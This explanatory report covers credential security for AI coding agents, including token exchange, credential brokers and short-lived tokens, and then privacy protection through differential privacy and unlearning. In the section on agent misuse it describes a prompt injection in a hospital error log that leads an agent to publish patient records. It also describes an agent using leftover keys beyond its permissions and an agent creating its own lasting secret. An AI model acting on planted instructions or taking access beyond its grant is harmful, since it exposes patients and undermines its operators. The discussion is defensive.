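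Automation reduces mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. Heaton (2026), in *Let's Encrypt certificates drop to 64 days in February*, describes a test of common renewal programs with the new 64-day certificates. Current versions renewed around day 42, when Let's Encrypt told them to, but some older installations of one program would have renewed only after the certificate had expired. Let's Encrypt's *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026) advises owners to search their scripts for fixed intervals such as 60 or 80 days and to renew after two thirds of the lifetime instead. Ristić points out that if a seven-day certificate fails to renew on day four, the owner has three days to fix the problem, or about one working day if the failure happens at a weekend.

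NIST's guideline SP 800-63B also advised against routine changes to people's passwords in 2017, and its 2025 revision forbids organisations that follow it from requiring them. People who have to change a password often make a small, predictable change, such as turning "Summer2026!" into "Autumn2026!". In 2010, researchers at the University of North Carolina found that, for 17% of the old university accounts they studied, someone who knew a previous password could guess the next one within about five tries. Frequent changes also encourage people to choose simpler passwords or write them down.

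None of this applies to a key that a computer generates at random. A thief who has the hospital's old AWS key knows nothing about the new one and would still have to search up to $2^{240}$ possibilities. Programs also don't need keys that are easy to remember. But predictability depends on how someone created the credential, so if a developer made up the password for a database, its replacement may be just as predictable as any other password, even if only programs ever enter it.

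NIST still requires a password change when there is evidence that the password has been stolen. The owner of a key exposed to an AI system may never get such evidence, since the AI providers in the Dragos experiment hadn't noticed their own break-ins. Automatic key changes limit the damage from such leaks even if no one detects them.

Replacing machine-generated keys can cause outages, which is a good reason not to replace hundreds of them by hand. It is a weaker reason not to automate the process, because automation also forces an organisation to find out where it uses each key. An organisation that replaces its keys every month is less likely to find itself in an emergency without knowing what a replacement will break.

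Rotation also does little against a thief who acts quickly. Some attackers in the Dragos experiment used leaked AWS keys to try to create their own user accounts. If the hospital's thief succeeded, the new account would keep working after the hospital replaced its key, so the hospital would also have to go through AWS's activity logs and remove whatever the thief had set up.

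## How can an AI agent be given access without lasting secrets?

The key in the hospital programmer's log was dangerous because anyone who copied it could use it until somebody revoked it. An agent can do the same work without such a long-lived key. The platform that runs the agent can confirm the agent's identity, and another service can exchange that confirmation for a token that soon expires. A separate program can then add the token to the agent's requests, so the token never enters the model's context.

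Suppose the hospital replaces the debugging session with a nightly job. A coding agent starts on a GitHub server, reads the day's error log from the hospital's AWS storage, looks for the cause of any fault and proposes a fix in the code repository. It needs access to the log, the repository and the language model it runs on.

### Proving which program is running

When GitHub starts a workload (a running program), it can confirm which repository and branch the workload came from by issuing an identity token. This is a short text that names the issuer (GitHub), the workload, the service the token is for and the expiry time. GitHub signs the token with a private key and publishes the matching public key, so any service can check the signature. The workload doesn't have to store a password, because it can get a new token on every run.

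Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* explains how the company's API accepts these tokens. An administrator registers GitHub as a trusted issuer, creates a service account (an account for a program instead of a person) and writes a rule that links the two. The hospital's rule could require the token to name the appointment system's repository and its main branch. If someone copies the code to another repository and runs it there, Anthropic will reject the token because it names the wrong repository.

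OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes a similar arrangement and recommends exact conditions over broad ones. A rule that accepts every repository in the hospital's account would also accept a forgotten test project that dozens of people can edit. Workloads on a company's own servers can use SPIFFE, an open standard for naming and identifying programs. Defakto's *Tutorial* shows how to use it to get access to Claude.

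### Exchanging the proof for a token

The job sends its identity token to Anthropic, which checks the signature and the rule and returns an access token. The administrator can set the access token to last between one minute and 24 hours. The default is one hour, though Anthropic's set-up wizard fills in ten minutes. OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* gives a maximum lifetime of one hour for its access tokens, which never outlast the identity token.

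The job renews its access token by repeating the exchange with a new identity token. By default, Anthropic accepts an identity token with a serial number only once, so a thief who finds a used one in a log can't exchange it again. AWS offers a similar exchange for the error log, with temporary credentials that can only read one storage folder.

These tokens expire quickly, but they aren't automatically limited to one task. By default, an Anthropic token gives the same access as an ordinary API key. An OpenAI token gives the same access as the service account, unless the administrator narrows it. The hospital therefore has to create a separate service account for the nightly job and remove every permission the job doesn't need.

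A leftover API key can also defeat this arrangement, because Anthropic's software uses the key if it finds both a key and the settings for the token exchange. Anthropic advises customers to set up the exchange, remove the key from every place that supplies it, confirm that the job now uses tokens, and only then delete the key.

### Keeping the token out of the context

If the agent handles the token itself, the token can end up in the context, and from there in a transcript, a memory note or the provider's logs. A credential broker is a program that prevents this by holding the credentials outside the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent runs. The agent sends a request without a credential. The broker checks whether the agent may contact that address, adds the credential, forwards the request and returns the reply.

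Anthropic recommends this design in its guide to deploying Claude Code securely and uses a broker for agents it hosts. Anthropic says it keeps the tokens for outside services in a vault. When the model calls a tool, a proxy receives a token that identifies only the session, fetches the real credential from the vault and makes the call.

Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, puts a placeholder in the sandbox where the key would normally be. A proxy on the user's computer swaps in the real key as the request leaves, so an agent that prints all its variables prints only the placeholder. The agent doesn't need to see a credential that a person supplies, either. OpenClaw's *Secrets* describes a tool that lets an agent ask for a credential, which the user types into a separate prompt, and the agent learns only that the credential now exists.

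Encryption makes brokers harder to build. Most requests use HTTPS, which hides their contents from any program in between. The broker can decrypt and re-encrypt them, but then the sandbox has to trust a certificate that the broker controls. Alternatively, the agent can call a tool outside the sandbox that makes its own authenticated request. Some connections need a separate solution. For example, according to its documentation, a broker called Superserve doesn't add credentials to database connections or to SSH, a common method of remote login.

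The nightly job's tokens expire automatically when it finishes. They never enter the transcript or the agent's memory, so nobody has to purge them.

### Tokens that work only for their holder

An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which a service accepts from anyone who presents it. A bound token works only for a program that also has a particular private key. In 2023, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published DPoP, a method for binding tokens. The program creates a key pair and sends the public key when it requests a token. The issuer writes a fingerprint of that key into the token. With every request, the program then includes a short proof, signed with the private key, that contains the address it is contacting, the time and a fingerprint of the token. Someone who copies the token from a log can't sign a new proof without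 the private key.

Attackers widely use bearer tokens. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, summarises a campaign that the security company Huntress traced from July to September 2026. The attackers captured tokens that Microsoft 365 had issued after a complete login, including the second factor, and replayed them from their own servers, sometimes within minutes. They got into 97 accounts at 79 organisations.

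Binding stops a thief from replaying a token copied from its owner. It helps less when attackers relay the login, as some did in this campaign, because the token then goes to the attackers' program, which could supply its own key. Binding would protect a nightly job better, because there is no login page where someone could be tricked. If the private key is stored next to the token, however, a thief will take both, so the broker is a good place to keep the key.

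The access tokens from OpenAI's exchange are not bound to the job that requested them. A job that identifies itself with a certificate must also present an accepted certificate with each API request, but OpenAI checks the certificate and the token separately, so the token works with any accepted certificate.

Companies already use most parts of this design, but much of the guidance written specifically for agents is unfinished:

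| Part | Final or in use | Draft or trial |
|---|---|---|
| Workload identity and token exchange | IETF standards from 2015 and 2020; Anthropic's and OpenAI's APIs | OpenAI's version for its coding agent Codex, in beta |
| Credential brokers | Anthropic's hosted agents; Docker's sandboxes | Anthropic's tunnels to private tool servers, a research preview in May 2026 |
| Bound tokens | IETF standards from 2020 and 2023 | |
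| Rules for agents | MCP's authorization rules, which are optional; OWASP's list of agent risks | An IETF draft; a NIST concept paper |

VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials* describes the tunnels and reports that agents in most deployments still carry their tokens.

Under the 2025 versions of MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools, a tool server that follows the authorization rules may accept only tokens issued for it and may not pass them on to other services. In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, listed identity and privilege abuse among its ten main risks for agents. According to Molleti's *Anthropic Just Killed the API Key*, engineers at AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity and other companies wrote the IETF draft on agent authentication. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so this one has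 no official standing yet. NIST's February 2026 concept paper asked for comments on how to identify and authorize agents but set no requirements.

### How much a short lifetime helps

Suppose a token with lifetime $L$ leaks at a random moment, and someone tries it after a delay $D$. The time left on the token when it leaks is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $L$, so the chance that it still works is

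$$P=\begin{cases}\dfrac{L-D}{L} & \text{if } D<L\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

| Lifetime | Tried after 10 seconds | Tried after 5 minutes | Tried after 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 minutes | 98% | 50% | 0% |
| 15 minutes | 99% | 67% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 99.7% | 92% | 0% |
| 24 hours | 99.99% | 99.7% | 0% |
| 1 year | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 51% |

The last column represents a key that got into training data and that someone extracted from the finished model 180 days later. A key with a shorter lifetime would be useless by then, whether or not the developer could remove it from the weights, so machine unlearning is unnecessary for such credentials.

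The first two columns are closer to what happens when an intruder reads a provider's logs as they come in. Microsoft says AI tools have cut the time needed to exploit exposed credentials from hours to seconds, though the claim appears in a post about its own detection product. An attacker that fast can almost always use a stolen token before it expires, even if the token lasts only ten minutes.

A shorter lifetime still limits the damage. If a token with lifetime $L$ still works when the thief first tries it after a delay $D$, it has $(L-D)/2$ left on average. With a five-minute delay, that is 27.5 minutes for a one-hour token and 2.5 minutes for a ten-minute one. A thief can copy a few passwords in 2.5 minutes, but perhaps not a whole patient database.

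The formula underestimates the risk if leaks don't happen at random moments. If a program logs its token as soon as it receives it, the token leaks with its full lifetime left, so a 15-minute token leaked this way will always work five minutes later. Someone who can keep reading the log can also take the next token.

### Five minutes from a search to a key vault

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (November 2026) reports that attackers were using AI agents to find and exploit leaked credentials. According to the report, they used ARTEX, an open-source framework for security testing, to search GitHub for the secrets that applications use to log in.

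Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), a sponsored article by a GitGuardian employee, describes an agent that found an application's secret in public code and signed in to the owner's Microsoft cloud account as that application. Five minutes after starting its search, the agent began copying data from Azure Key Vault, a service that stores passwords and keys. Some of its requests failed because they used the wrong interface version, but it corrected this without human help and succeeded about 28 seconds later.

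Other intrusions followed the same pattern. From October 28, intruders using a single internet address signed in to several organisations' accounts with leaked but still valid credentials, according to *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026). Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used the framework, including Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group known for breaking into American telephone companies.

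The five minutes ran from the start of the search, and the secret may have been public for much longer. *500,000 Active Credentials Left Exposed on GitHub* (Arghire, 2026) reports more than half a million working credentials in public repositories. A one-hour token in the code would probably have expired before the agent found it. A faster attacker might watch for new uploads and try each token within five minutes. Then a one-hour token would still work 92% of the time and a 15-minute token 67% of the time.

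But the agent found a client secret, which an application uses to request tokens. Rewterz's *Azure AD bug lets attackers steal credentials* describes how an attacker can use a leaked client secret to generate valid access tokens. Each token expires, but the attacker can request another until somebody revokes the secret. $L$ in the formula must therefore be the lifetime of the longest-lasting secret that can be used to gain access. Workload identity would have removed the need for a client secret that could leak.

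Attackers don't need special tools to search for secrets. GitGuardian counted about 45 frameworks of this kind, including variants, and only four came with a secret scanner. In a test, the company gave an ARTEX agent without a scanner a simulated GitHub repository with nine credentials planted in settings files, old versions and side branches. The agent easily found a deleted AWS key in the repository's history.

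### When the agent misuses its access

A broker prevents an agent from leaking its credentials, but the agent can still misuse the access they give. Suppose someone types an instruction into the hospital's appointment form to copy the patient list into a public repository, and the text ends up in the error log. The agent should treat the log as data, but models sometimes follow instructions planted in what they read, which is called prompt injection. If the agent follows this instruction, it sends a request to GitHub, which it is allowed to contact, and the broker adds the token. The request makes the patient list public without leaking the token.

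Anthropic warns that an agent can send data to any domain on the broker's list. The hospital could limit the damage by allowing only certain actions, such as proposing changes in one repository. Microsoft advises that an agent should never combine untrusted input, access to sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. The nightly job has all three. The hospital could split it between one agent that reads the log and describes the fault, and another that writes the fix without access to the log. The description could still contain a planted instruction, so a person would have to check it.

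Microsoft gives this advice in a post about a flaw in Claude Code's GitHub integration. Until Anthropic fixed the flaw in May 2026, planted text could make the agent reveal an API key held in its environment. A broker would have kept the key out of that environment.

An agent can also bypass the broker if it finds other credentials. McDaniel (2026) points out in *AI Insider Threat* that keys in settings files and logs, as well as open login sessions, let an agent act under someone else's identity, however narrow its own permissions are. If the old AWS key is still in the log folder, the nightly job can use it. So the hospital has to find and remove its lasting keys as well as stop issuing new ones.

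Molleti points out that workload identity establishes which program is making a request, but not for whom. If doctors and billing clerks use the same agent through one service account, a clerk could ask it for records that only doctors may see. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that can be made to use its authority for someone who lacks it. The IETF's 2020 standard for token exchange allows a token to identify both the user and the program acting for them, but this only helps if the service receiving the token checks both.

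### Stolen refresh tokens and issuing keys

Applications that act for a person often keep a refresh token, which can last for months, and exchange it for new access tokens. In August 2025, attackers stole tokens from Drift, an AI chat service that many companies had connected to their customer databases at Salesforce. The attackers copied data from those databases and searched it for AWS keys and passwords. Google's investigators estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations.

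One defence against stolen refresh tokens is to let each token work only once, with the issuer returning a new one at every exchange. If a used token turns up again, two parties must have had it, and the issuer can cancel the whole series. OpenAI's exchange for workloads avoids the problem by not issuing refresh tokens.

A private key that an application uses to request tokens can be even more valuable. GitHub Apps, which are programs that automate work on repositories, use these keys to obtain tokens that last an hour, but the keys themselves have no expiry date. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* that GitGuardian found 474 such keys that still worked, some with administrator access. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* that criminals also use ARTEX agents to steal signing certificates.

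An agent with too many permissions could create a lasting secret itself. The security company Red Canary describes a hypothetical case in which an agent adds a new client secret to the template behind its own identity in Microsoft's system. Anyone who copied that secret could use it long after the agent's tokens expired. The nightly job should therefore not have permission to create credentials.

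### What happens when the issuer fails

Services that accept GitHub's identity tokens depend on GitHub to protect its signing key. Anyone who stole that key could forge a token for any workload. In 2023, a hacking group linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge tokens and read email at 22 organisations, including the US State Department. The key dated from 2016, and the US Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys in 2021, after the manual process contributed to a large outage.

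Other services may keep accepting a stolen key after its issuer withdraws it. OpenAI stores issuers' public keys for ten minutes, so for up to ten minutes after the withdrawal a thief might still be able to exchange forged identity tokens for access tokens, and could then use the last access token for up to an hour. OpenAI also doesn't check whether a job's certificate has been revoked, so a thief could keep using a stolen certificate to get tokens until it expires or an administrator changes the settings.

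Outages are the other risk. Anthropic's software tries to renew a token two minutes before it expires. If it can't reach the token service, it keeps using the old token and tries again 30 seconds before expiry. If that also fails, the agent's requests fail. Suppose the token service goes down for five minutes at a random moment. The current token then has between two minutes and its full lifetime $L$ left, and the outage interrupts the agent if less than 5.5 minutes remain. With $L$ in minutes, and at least 5.5, the chance of that is

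$$\frac{5.5-2}{L-2}$$

A short outage has a 44% chance of interrupting the agent if the token lasts ten minutes, and a 6% chance if it lasts an hour. But the shorter lifetime also lowers, from 92% to 50%, the chance that a thief can still use the token after five minutes. A nightly job can try again later, but if staff in an emergency department rely on the agent, the hospital might prefer the longer lifetime.

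### Decoys and automatic replacement

Expiry limits the damage from thefts that nobody notices, but an owner who notices a theft can act before the credential expires. Decoy credentials like those in the Dragos experiment can alert the owner. The hospital could put different decoys in the agent's settings file, the log folder and the repository, so an alert would show where the thief had been. In April 2025, a decoy alerted the software company Grafana Labs that someone had stolen secrets from its automated GitHub jobs.

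A thief who finds one real key and four decoys and tries them in random order has an 80% chance of trying a decoy first. The alert may still come too late, because AWS usually takes about five minutes to deliver the log entries that reveal the use of a decoy key, as long as the ARTEX agent needed to reach the key vault. Attackers can also recognize some decoys without using them, because the identifier of an AWS key encodes the account number, and some account numbers belong to well-known decoy services. The hospital's own agent might find a decoy, try it and cause a false alarm.

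Scanners can speed up the response when a key becomes public. GitHub notifies many issuers when it finds one of their keys in a public repository, and some of them disable the key immediately. AWS instead blocks certain risky actions, such as creating new users, and leaves the owner to replace the key. Scanning doesn't help with keys that leak in private, such as through a provider's logs, or with passwords that have no recognizable format.

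### Revoke first or replace first?

An owner who learns of a leaked key can revoke it at once or wait until every program has moved to a new one. GitGuardian recommends waiting in The Hacker News, with the motto "Revoke last, never first".

*React2STEAL Exploits React2Shell via GitHub Actions* (McDaniel, 2026), from the same company, describes attackers who use a flaw in web servers to steal keys and then post them in public repositories. McDaniel advises fixing the flaw, then revoking every secret the server could reach.

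The two recommendations fit different levels of risk. Let $q$ be the chance that someone misuses the key during the changeover, $H$ the harm this would do and $C$ the cost of the outage that immediate revocation would cause. Revoking first is better if

$$qH>C$$

Suppose an outage of the appointment system would cost the hospital €20,000, and the theft of its patient database would cost €2 million. Revoking the key first is better if the chance of misuse is above 1%. For a key in a public repository, the ARTEX cases suggest the chance is far higher, especially if the changeover takes days. If the key has only reached one AI provider's logs, the chance may be lower, but the hospital can't measure it. For a system that controls medical equipment, an outage could do more harm than a theft.

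If the hospital knows what the old key is for, it may also be able to reduce the key's permissions at once to only those the appointment system needs, and replace the key afterwards. This limits what a thief can do with the key and avoids an outage.

A broker makes the decision easier because the hospital only has to change the key in one place. With Superserve, the broker in the Mintlify documentation, new sessions use the new key immediately, while running sessions keep the old one until they restart. Revoking the old key at once would therefore interrupt only the agents already running.

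Revoking a client secret, however, doesn't necessarily cancel the tokens already obtained with it. Many services check only a token's signature and expiry date, and Microsoft's access tokens usually last 60 to 90 minutes. An attacker who requested one just before the revocation could keep copying data for more than an hour.

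## What protects information that cannot be replaced?

In September 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) announced that hackers had stolen the fingerprints of about 5.6 million people. It had earlier put the number at 1.1 million, but then found more fingerprints in archived records. The hackers had broken into background investigation files and also stolen the Social Security numbers of 21.5 million people. According to OPM (2015), federal experts thought thieves could do little with fingerprints at the time, though new technology might change that.

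People can easily change a password but not a fingerprint, as Fortune (2015) pointed out. An office that opens its doors by fingerprint can in effect revoke the prints by switching to cards, but the prints still identify their owners. A foreign government that had the prints could recognize an American intelligence officer at its border, whatever name was on the passport.

The US government gave victims of the OPM breach ten years of credit monitoring and identity-theft insurance. Nextgov's *10 years after OPM data breach, identity protection benefits for affected feds* (2026) reports that they have been receiving notices that this is ending. In August 2026 two Democrats in Congress proposed extending the cover for life. CyberScoop's *Lawmakers spring to save ID theft services for OPM breach victims* quotes one of them, Senator Mark Warner, as saying of stolen data that "you don't get it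 back". OPM considers the programme too expensive for the number of claims. But fraud insurance pays nothing when a foreign government identifies a spy, so a low number of claims doesn't show that the stolen data is harmless.

The hospital cannot revoke the HIV diagnosis in its log the way it could revoke a credential. The patient's protection depends on what the hospital did before the log left its computers and on how well the systems that received the log can remove information.

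### Sending less

A system can sometimes use irreplaceable information without receiving it. A phone with a fingerprint reader can compare the finger with a record in its own security chip and, if they match, use a secret key to log in to a website. The website never receives the fingerprint. If someone breaks into the website, the user can replace the key.

The coding agent in the hospital example didn't need to know who the patient was either. Before the log leaves the hospital, a program could replace each name and record number with a placeholder such as PATIENT_1 and store the pairs in a table on the hospital's server. When the agent's reply includes PATIENT_1, the program puts the name back. The provider's logs, the KV cache and any model later trained on the session contain only the placeholder.

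This works only for names the program recognizes, so a misspelled name or a nickname may get through. The table also needs protection, because anyone who has both the table and the log can reverse the substitution. Placeholders can also hide the bug. If the appointment system crashes on names with an apostrophe, the agent won't find the fault, because PATIENT_1 has no apostrophe.

The bigger danger is that the rest of the line identifies the patient. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney, then a student at MIT, found the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts in hospital data from which a state agency had removed the names. She compared the data with a public voter list. Six people in Cambridge shared the governor's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his postcode.

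This result was to be expected. A city of 500,000 has about 250,000 women, or eight or nine for each possible birth date over 80 years. If the city has 50 postcodes, most combinations of birth date and postcode fit one woman or none. Free text can also reveal personal details. In 2023, researchers at ETH Zurich had GPT-4 guess details such as income and place of residence from people's Reddit posts, and its first guess was right up to 85% of the time. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) cite several studies in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* to support their view that simple anonymization offers too little protection.

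The program can also remove birth dates, postcodes and appointment times, but an agent looking for a scheduling error may need the times. The program should at least use new placeholders for every session. If the same patient is PATIENT_1 for a year, someone who reads the provider's logs can combine all the small details recorded about that patient in that time.

### Limiting what one text can teach a model

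Placeholders protect what a program recognizes as sensitive. Differential privacy instead limits the effect of each training text on the model, so nobody has to know which texts are sensitive.

Let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that differ in one record, which only one of them contains. $A$ is the training procedure, which involves some randomness, and $S$ is any set of models that it might produce. Training is differentially private if, for every such pair and every $S$,

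$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta$$

The privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. With $\varepsilon=2$, a given result can be at most $e^2\approx7.4$ times as likely with the record as without it. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that the hospital's log was in the training set. Leaving $\delta$ aside, nothing the attacker learns from the model can justify raising that estimate above 6.9%. If the estimate started at 50%, the limit is 88%. Real attacks usually achieve much less than these limits.

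Developers get this guarantee by changing how the model learns from each batch of text. Let $g_i$ be the adjustment to the weights that text $i$ calls for. The program shortens any adjustment that is longer than a fixed limit $C$, adds up the adjustments of all $B$ texts in the batch, and adds random noise in proportion to $C$:

$$\bar g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\text{noise}\right)$$

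If only one text contains the pharmacy's door code, 4821, its push towards that code is at most $C$ long, and the noise largely hides it. Thousands of texts push the model towards correct grammar, and together they outweigh the noise. According to NIST's presentation of its guidelines on the subject, a smaller $\varepsilon$ requires more noise and gives more privacy but less accuracy.

### What VaultGemma gave up

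When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, the 1-billion-weight model was the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start. In the technical report *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) give a privacy guarantee of $\varepsilon\le2$ for sequences of 1,024 tokens. To test for memorization, they gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no memorization, whereas every earlier Gemma model they compared it with showed some.

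The model paid for this in quality. The report compares it with an ordinary Gemma model of the same size and with a somewhat larger version of GPT-2, from 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google puts VaultGemma about five years behind models without this protection. Training it also took a lot of computation. In the announcement *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) advise developers to train a much smaller model on much larger batches than usual, because larger batches reduce the effect of the noise. VaultGemma was trained on 100,000 batches of about 518,000 sequences each, or 53 trillion tokens in all. At six operations per weight per token, that is about 3.2 × 10²³ operations, nearly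 half of what an ordinary model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens needs.

The training procedure treats a rare disease described on two web pages much like a private fact and suppresses both, which produces the large gap in general knowledge. Ramesh and colleagues found that the models often fill such gaps with false statements. They had several models write encyclopedia articles and used another model to check each claim against Wikipedia. On scientific topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although it was released before those Wikipedia articles were written. The automatic checker agreed only partly with human judges, but both found more false claims in articles by the private models they scored.

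Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of made-up countries. Without differential privacy, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With $\varepsilon$ at 13 or below, it didn't learn even facts that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. The figure of 900 doesn't apply to large models, since VaultGemma evidently learned facts at $\varepsilon\le2$, probably because its very large batches dilute the noise. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand records is closer to the GPT-2 experiment.

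### Facts that appear more than once

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence at a time. Sinha and McKenna state that the model may learn a fact that appears in several sequences. For $k$ copies, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon=2$, the factor is 7.4 for one copy and 55 for two. For five copies it is about 22,000, so the guarantee provides almost no limit.

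Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested this weak spot with about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained on the same kind of data without differential privacy. In one case, when given half of a random-looking identifier, VaultGemma produced the other half, which it could hardly have guessed. This result is compatible with Google's because Google used an easier test, a random sample, which consists mostly of passages that occur once and that models rarely memorize anyway.

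A diagnosis that appears in only one log line therefore gets strong protection, but one that several newspapers reported does not. When it is clear which data belongs to which person, Sinha and McKenna recommend that developers apply the guarantee to everything from one person instead of to single sequences. This works for hospital records, which can be grouped by patient, but not for text from the open web.

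Developers can also apply differential privacy only to fine-tuning, which takes much less computation than applying it to pre-training. Google has fine-tuned models with many billions of weights this way. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), a paper on Google's software for the method, mentions only one model pre-trained with differential privacy, VaultGemma. Private fine-tuning protects the hospital's records but doesn't remove anything the model memorized earlier, and Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that calling such a model private creates a false sense of security.

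Differential privacy limits the influence of the training data but, as Xu and colleagues point out, it doesn't fulfill later requests to remove some of that data. Eliminating all influence would require $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta=0$. The model's probabilities would then stay the same as records were removed one by one until the training set was empty, which means the model would have learned nothing from the data.

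### Splitting the training data

Some researchers have instead designed models so that developers can remove data exactly. In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues randomly divide the training data into parts called shards and train a separate model on each. The models answer a question by majority vote. If the patient's record is in shard 7, the developer retrains only model 7 without the record, because the other models were not trained on it. Unlike approximate unlearning, this method gives the same range of possible results as training without the record from the start.

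The developer can also train each model on its shard one slice at a time and save the weights before each new slice. If the record was in slice 40 of 50, retraining can start from the weights saved after slice 39.

With 20 shards, one request means retraining a twentieth of the system. But requests add up quickly. If there are $S$ shards, a random request misses a given shard with probability $1-1/S$, and $k$ requests all miss it with probability $(1-1/S)^k$. The expected number of shards that need retraining is therefore

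$$S\left(1-\left(1-\frac1S\right)^k\right)$$

For 20 requests and 20 shards, this comes to 12.8, so a developer that handles the requests together still has to repeat almost two thirds of the training. The table compares this calculation with the speed-ups that Bourtoule and colleagues measured using 20 shards of 50 slices each:

| Requests | Shards hit, of 20 | Calculated speed-up from shards alone | Measured speed-up with slices |
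|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 4.63 (shopping records) |
| 18 | 12.1 | 1.7 | 2.45 (pictures of house numbers) |
| 20 | 12.8 | 1.6 | |
| 39 | 17.3 | 1.2 | 1.36 (ImageNet photographs) |
| 60 | 19.1 | 1.05 | |

Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding stops saving time at about three requests per shard. Twenty models each trained on a twentieth of the data can also be much less accurate than one model trained on all of it. Accuracy fell by under 2 percentage points on the two simple tasks but by 19.45 points on the photographs. Starting each model from weights already trained on other data reduced the loss on the photographs to about 2 points, but then the guarantee doesn't cover the other data.

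These experiments sorted images and shopping records. A language model split into 20 parts would have to run all 20 for every token it writes, and each part would have much less text to learn from. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that the guarantee also assumes people decide what to delete without looking at the model. But a patient may ask for deletion because the model has repeated her diagnosis. Who asks then depends partly on how the shards happened to be drawn, so the requests can carry information about the data. The paper shows that developers can restore a guarantee for such cases, partly by drawing the shards independently of one another.

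### Parts that can be detached

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) split a language model by data owner instead of at random. They first trained a model with 7 billion weights on public text. Each data owner then receives a copy, freezes it, and trains an additional component, called an expert, on its own data. The finished model contains all the experts and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. A hospital could contribute an expert without sharing its records and withdraw the expert later, and the model would keep working without further training.

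Shi and colleagues used seven collections of data, such as news and computer code, to stand in for private ones. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly changed its other results. In a smaller test with four collections, the model trained on split data scored 47.8 on average, far above the 36.9 of the public model alone and a few points below the 51.5 of an ordinary model that trained on everything together with twice the computation.

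Shi and colleagues also tried to extract 10,000 training documents from the mathematics expert. They succeeded with 0.7% of them when the expert was part of the full model. They also succeeded with 0.1% using a public model that had never seen the mathematics data, presumably because some texts are easy to predict. So a small share of a hospital's records could leak while its expert is in use. The researchers recommend using differential privacy when training experts on sensitive data.

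The design can remove only whole collections of records. To delete one patient's records, the hospital would have to retrain its expert without them. In the experiment, training an expert took 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of what the public model needed, which is practical once a year but not every week. Removing a collection can also leave a faint trace if the developers took the optional step of tuning the router on public documents resembling the private ones. The hospital's data influenced the choice of those documents, so strict deletion would require repeating that step.

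### Context that can be deleted exactly

Deleting a passage exactly from an ordinary model's KV cache requires reprocessing all the later text. SMem, which Wang and Liu (2026) describe in *Memory as a Cache*, avoids this. One part of the model converts each 64-token block of text into stored entries, independently of the other blocks. A second part, the reader, combines information from the blocks when it generates an answer but never changes the stored entries.

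Deleting a block then means discarding its entries. Because no other entry depended on the block, the remaining memory is exactly what it would have been if the model had never processed the block, whatever the model's weights are. If the block with the diagnosis also contains something useful, the system can process those 64 tokens again without the diagnosis. In all 40 settings that Wang and Liu tested, deleting the block that contained a planted item reduced the model's success in retrieving the item to the level of a model that had never seen it.

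With SMem, deleting a block and generating the next text was 8.5 to 452 times faster than recomputing the later entries of an ordinary model. The speedup was largest when the text had 4,096 blocks, or about 262,000 tokens, and the deleted block was near the beginning. But Wang and Liu trained SMem on texts of only 1,024 tokens. At four times that length, it found planted items in distant blocks only 14% to 28% of the time, although the ordinary models in the same test almost never found them. The speed figures therefore show how fast deletion would be in a long text, but not that SMem can use such a text well.

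SMem predicted text about as well as a comparable ordinary model. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was between 4.7% lower and 2.8% higher, depending on the training settings. That comparison used a simple method of marking each token's position. Most current models use another method, called rotary positions. An ordinary model with rotary positions did 7% to 9% better than SMem, and a version of SMem with rotary positions closed 29% to 59% of the gap.

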